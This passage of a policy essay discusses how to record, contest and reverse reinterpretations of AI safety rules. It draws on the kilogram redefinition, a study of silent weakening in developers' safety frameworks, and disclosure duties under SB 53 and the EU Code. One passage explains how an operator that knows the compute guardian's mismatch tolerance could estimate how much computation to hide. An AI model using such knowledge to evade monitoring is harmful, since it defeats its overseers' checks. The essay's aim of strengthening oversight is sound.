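The old and new definitions would agree only if scientists first measured the Planck constant very accurately in terms of the old kilogram. The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which represents national measurement institutes, therefore published conditions for the change. CCM (2010) required at least three independent experiments, using both methods, with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 10⁸, or 50 micrograms in a kilogram. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸, and the results had to be consistent at the 95% level of confidence. CCM (2013) required "consistent values" but didn't specify a confidence level. It also required direct comparisons with the old prototype and a validated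 procedure for passing the new kilogram on to users.

These conditions resemble the tests for a remapping. The prototype corresponds to a shared case, the independent experiments correspond to separate translations, and the procedure was rehearsed. CCM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017) records that five laboratories used the new methods to measure the mass of the same travelling weights, with a link back to the prototype. Four agreed within one standard uncertainty and the fifth within two. When a delegate asked why the agreement was so good, Nielsen, from the Danish institute, said that the participants had in effect known what the results would be. Steele, from the Canadian institute, disagreed and described how rigorously his laboratory had worked. Teams that translate a safety rule could avoid such an argument by submitting sealed results before seeing anyone else's.

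By May 2017 the measurements were precise enough to show that they disagreed. A chi-squared test compares the spread of results with the spread their stated uncertainties predict. Nielsen reported that results from three independent experiments failed this test badly, with about a 0.15% probability that the discrepancy arose by chance. The full set of results would have passed if the committee had excluded one new measurement on a silicon sphere, but the German and Japanese institutes trusted that measurement more than the earlier ones from the same project. Nielsen concluded that the first two conditions were not strictly fulfilled without an adjustment, but that the conditions as a whole had been met "in spirit". The German institute held that they had not been met and proposed waiting four years.

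The committee went ahead. CCM (2017) lists the conditions as met, but it says only that the three experiments "yield values" and drops the word "consistent". It also acknowledges that the latest results fail the chi-squared test, and adds that the final value should suit even the most demanding applications. The experts who recommend values for physical constants then widened the value's uncertainty from 6 to 10 parts in 10⁹ to cover the disagreement (Wood and Pachucki, 2017, *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants*). They also chose the number of digits so that the old prototype would keep its value of exactly one kilogram. In October the committee's parent body, CIPM (2017), noted simply that the agreed conditions "are now met".

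The laboratories still disagree, so national institutes share a consensus value instead of relying on their own experiments. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes this as a temporary arrangement until the experiments agree well enough. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) averages the last three comparisons, which would have put the old prototype 15 micrograms below one kilogram. The previous figure was 7 micrograms below, and a task group limits each change to 5 micrograms to spare users sudden jumps. The value in force since March 2026 is therefore 12 micrograms below, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

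Going ahead was probably reasonable, because the discrepancies were tiny and the consensus value kept everyone's weights in line. But doing so waived the conditions, and the official statement that they were met conceals this. Anyone can still discover the waiver by comparing the versions, which is a strong argument for publishing a test in advance. An authorising body that adopts a remapping despite a failed test should say that the test failed, who waived it and why.

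### Why safety concepts rarely allow this

Metrologists could compare the old standard with the new one on a balance. They had two methods based on different physics, so a single mistake was unlikely to affect both. They could state the uncertainty of each result in micrograms and ask users how many micrograms mattered. If the two methods disagreed, at least one experiment contained an error, and averaging the results was a sensible compromise until somebody found it.

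No reference model defines a concept like "unusually capable model", and two teams that disagree about the fleet may both have their facts right. If one concludes that the fleet needs a licence after 100 days and the other after 27 years, the average is nearly 14 years, which neither team's reasoning supports. Widening the uncertainty until the two results overlap would only hide the need to choose between them. Users cannot state a tolerance either, because nobody has said how large an error in "capable" would be acceptable.

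Some parts of a specification can be measured, and for those an authorising body could copy the metrologists. Before it adopts any count of the fleet's operations, it could require two independent estimates to agree within a published margin, such as 10%. One estimate would come from the operator's logs and the other from electricity use and the number of chips. If they differ by a factor of two, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something, and the body should delay the new wording until the tester knows which.

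## Recording, contesting and reversing a remapping

The committee published each version of its list, so outsiders can tell that the metrologists waived one of their conditions. Published versions alone will not be enough to check a remapping of the training-run rule, because the new wording may share few terms with the old. Anyone checking the remapping will also need a way to challenge it, and the authorising body will need a way to undo it.

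### The audit record

An auditor needs both texts in full, with dates, and a fingerprint of each file so that nobody can replace it unnoticed. The drafter should also publish a table that pairs every old clause with its successor, including old clauses that have none and new clauses that replace nothing. For each row, the drafter should say whether the new clause is stricter, looser or the same, or decides something the old clause left open. Filling in such a table would have forced the drafter of restatement A to ask what happens to the run spread over 18 months.

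Each row also needs a reason tied to the recorded purpose, and the record should list the residual cases that the new wording settles. For the narrower version of A, the list would show that the fleet needs a licence but a fleet a quarter as fast never does. A reader who sees these results together can judge the wording without knowing how anyone counts operations.

The record should also list the people who approved the wording, any interest they have in the outcome, every test result, including failures, and any waivers. Someone other than the drafter should hold a copy.

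Anthropic already does part of this for its own safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. One goal from February 2026 concerned the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found at least as many ways around them as all the participants in its public reward scheme. Anthropic reported success in October, and readers can compare that report with the original target.

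### How AI developers disclose revisions

The best evidence on how organisations disclose revisions comes from AI developers' safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do if it is. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

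Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that ties the company to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

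Meta, for example, told readers that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that change as announced. In February 2026 Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to discussing them at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", which is a partial announcement because it identifies the commitment but not the direction of the change. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access, and left only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog covers this, so the change is silent. Zhu counts partial announcements as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient rate.

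Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight pairs where the company published an account. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account. Of the 392 changes, 64% were silent on the strict definition and 30% on the lenient one. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments lowers these rates to 49% and 20%.

Zhu also recorded the direction of change in all twelve pairs. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and without those mixed cases the share is 70%. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them made their frameworks stricter, which is doubtful, the share would fall to 48%.

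On the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient definition, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Companies therefore seem to have pointed readers to the right area about equally often for both kinds of change, but were less likely to state the direction when they had loosened something.

Longer accounts did not help much. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as silent under the strict definition. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For the smaller revision that followed, Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The redline showed all five material changes, including two that were silent in the company's written summaries,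 but readers could not tell from it whether those two made the policy stricter or looser.

Some revisions are harder to trace. Meta replaced a file without changing its version number, and the new text no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most advanced ones. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of a separate compliance framework, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody could check the changelog against them.

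Most of these changes are ordinary amendments to companies' own promises, so the study cannot show how often a supposed remapping hides an amendment. Only Zhu checked the coding by hand. Claude models assisted with the first pass and carried out the reliability checks, while Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputes. Two of the eight pairs with accounts come from the policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the strict figure looks more robust. Leaving a change out of a changelog also does not show intent. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new measures.

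Another review also found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (reported in Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

### A threshold that lost its baseline

One of Zhu's examples comes closer to a remapping, because Google DeepMind restated a threshold that it had tied to a particular period. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. One level concerned models that speed up AI research, and Version 3.0 restated it in September 2025.

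| Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | "Has been used" | Looser, because a model that could do this but has not yet done it no longer qualifies |
| Progress substantially accelerating "(e.g. 2x)" | No figure | Unclear, because readers lose the only guide to what "substantially" means |
| "from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | Unclear, but looser if later and faster years count as history |

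Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. They did not mention the lost baseline. Zhu therefore coded the change as partially announced, so it counts as silent only under the strict definition.

Under the new wording, each acceleration that falls short of the threshold can become part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose AI progress runs at 1.6 times the 2020–2024 rate for two years and then at 2.4 times that rate. The later rate is well over double the old baseline but only 50% faster than the previous two years. There may still have been a good reason for the change, since comparisons with 2020–2024 get harder as research methods change, and the doubling was only ever an example.

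The removal of "can" is easier to classify. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used to do so, met the old definition but does not meet the new one. Under the three-part test, the restatement is therefore an amendment, whatever one thinks of the baseline.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the new wording. It lists six changes since version 3.0, but for version 3.0 itself it gives only a date and a link. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each update, but the document does not name them. To its credit, DeepMind keeps the old texts available, and its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists all four versions. An outsider can therefore reconstruct the table above, but not the reasons for each row or the names of the people who approved it.

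### Disclosure duties in California and the EU

Developers have the strongest reason to revise a threshold when one of their models is about to reach it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. That does not mean OpenAI was loosening the framework, but readers especially need to know what changed when a rewrite comes at such a time.

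California regulates revisions of this kind through SB 53, and the EU does so through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu proposes a stronger duty, to list every material change.

| | SB 53 | EU Code | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Material modifications of a framework | Every update | Every material change to a commitment |
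| Developer supplies | The new text and a justification | A changelog of how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date | A list of the changes, with the direction of each |
| Recipient | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office, unredacted | Readers, who can check the list against the text |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update | None proposed |

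A company could meet either existing duty without telling readers what it had weakened. A justification explains why a framework changed, and a company could describe "how" it changed in one line about adjusting the update cadence. SB 53 also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A false changelog might therefore break the law, but it is less clear that an incomplete one would.

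The strict silence rate was 60% in the three pairs that ended before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five that ended afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to establish the law's effect, but there is no sign in them that it made revisions easier to follow.

Zhu's proposal would close much of this gap. But a company with vague commitments will have little to list, so the duty might encourage vagueness. Zhu also warns that companies might publish redlines that mark every edit without flagging the important ones.

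A complete list of changes is not enough for a remapping. Restatement B changes no earlier verdict, so its drafter could honestly report that no settled duty had become weaker without telling readers that it exempts the fleet. The duty to report changes should therefore extend to the residual cases that a new wording decides.

### What to keep secret

A full record also contains the results of the testers' search for loopholes. If testers find that a fleet running at a quarter of the usual speed never needs a licence, and the authorising body publishes this before closing the gap, every operator learns how to avoid review. Details of how the guardian detects violations are even more sensitive. An operator who knows that the guardian tolerates a 10% mismatch between the operator's logs and its electricity use can estimate how much computation it can hide. In biology, a precise description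 of a residual case might help someone build a weapon.

The law already allows for such concerns. *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The EU Code preserves legal duties of confidentiality for what companies send to the AI Office.

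Keeping verdicts secret is less useful than keeping detection methods secret. Operators need to read the rule to obey it, and a competent engineer could work out the quarter-speed gap from the text in minutes. Withholding that case would mainly keep it from the public, and the developer that chooses the redactions may have something to hide.

The authorising body could always publish the clause table and the directions, and seal a particular case or method only for a stated reason. An auditor independent of the drafter would read the sealed part. The body would publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed file so that anyone could later check it for changes, and would unseal the file on a fixed date or once it had closed the gap. SB 53's redaction clause sets no release date, so a company can keep the redacted text for five years without ever releasing it.

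### Who may object, and what an objection suspends

Companies usually have the best chance of being heard. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asked, in a statement published with it, for a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have extra duties for such models, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Their proposal would not help anyone who thinks the rule covers too few models.

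People who bear the risks of the fleet should be able to object as a developer can, by naming a disputed case, even though they have no access to the fleet's logs. A public advocate with a budget and access to the sealed part of the record could object on their behalf.

Objectors might have 60 days after the record appears. If the record omits a departure, the period should start only when someone discovers it, and the old verdict should stand until the authorising body approves the departure. This reverses the approach of *United States v. Bowen*, in which the plain words of a revision prevailed even though they may have been a mistake. It gives drafters a strong reason to list every departure, but it also makes the published text less reliable. An operator who followed that text in good faith should therefore face no penalty for past conduct, though it would have to comply from then on.

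In 60 days the fleet performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half the limit, so it matters which rule applies while an objection is pending. An objection should suspend new wording that would release the fleet from review, leaving the interim rule in place, but it should not suspend wording that would require a licence. The operator may then lose money because of a requirement that turns out to be wrong, which is a reason to decide the objection within weeks and perhaps to pay compensation.

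### Expiry unless the authorising body confirms

An authorising body that delegates remapping authority may not notice how its delegates use that authority. As a safeguard, each remapping could lapse after, say, twelve months unless the body votes to confirm it.

In an emergency, British public-health law lets ministers make regulations that take effect at once but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The 28 days exclude longer breaks in Parliament's sittings. England's first coronavirus lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, more than five weeks later. Members could only accept or reject them whole.

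A vote on a whole remapping would have the same weakness, and so did the repeated renewals of the fentanyl order. The authorising body should vote separately on each residual decision in the record. It could then confirm that continuous learners need licences but reject the twelve-month window. Only the residual decisions should lapse, because letting the translation of settled cases lapse too would unsettle rules that nobody disputes.

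The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and immediate emergency updates only in rare cases. A remapping made in an emergency should probably lapse sooner than an ordinary one, since fewer people will have checked it.

### When the old text cannot come back

Cancelling a new rule does not always restore the old one. In British law and American federal law, if a legislature repeals an Act that had repealed an earlier one, the earlier Act stays repealed unless the legislature expressly revives it. A specification should therefore state which version returns when a remapping lapses or is successfully challenged. The guardian's operator should preserve the old specification's text, the old world model, and a working copy of the guardian that used them.

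This is enough for ordinary training runs, but restoring the old text for the fleet also restores the original failure. Reversal also becomes less useful over time. If laboratories give up separate training runs altogether, the old wording will no longer apply to anything.

Some effects of a remapping also outlast it. If restatement B is in force for 90 days, the fleet learns from another 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and cancelling B does not remove what it learned. The authorising body could require the operator to save a copy of the weights on the day a remapping takes effect, so that the fleet can return to that state. This would not work if the operator had since published the weights, because nobody can recall every copy. An operator whose system runs only because of a residual decision should therefore not publish its weights until the authorising body has confirmed that decision.

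The authorising body also has to choose in advance what the guardian will enforce if the new wording is reversed and the old wording doesn't cover the case. Freezing the weights is a reasonable first choice, as it is before a remapping. But "weights" is also a category that may stop fitting, because a later kind of system may have nothing that can be frozen.

A second fallback should rely on as few categories as possible. For example, any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations in a year, for any purpose, would have to admit outside reviewers. The fleet would qualify however anyone defined its training. The rule would also cover large services that learn nothing, so it is too broad to keep for long. It would need a clause to stop operators from splitting the work among subsidiaries. Mistakes would do less harm because the rule requires a review, not a shutdown.

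The fallback should start automatically on a fixed date, because the people who would otherwise have to declare it may be the ones who failed to agree on a new wording. The operator should also rehearse it every year, since an untested fallback may depend on a category that has already failed.
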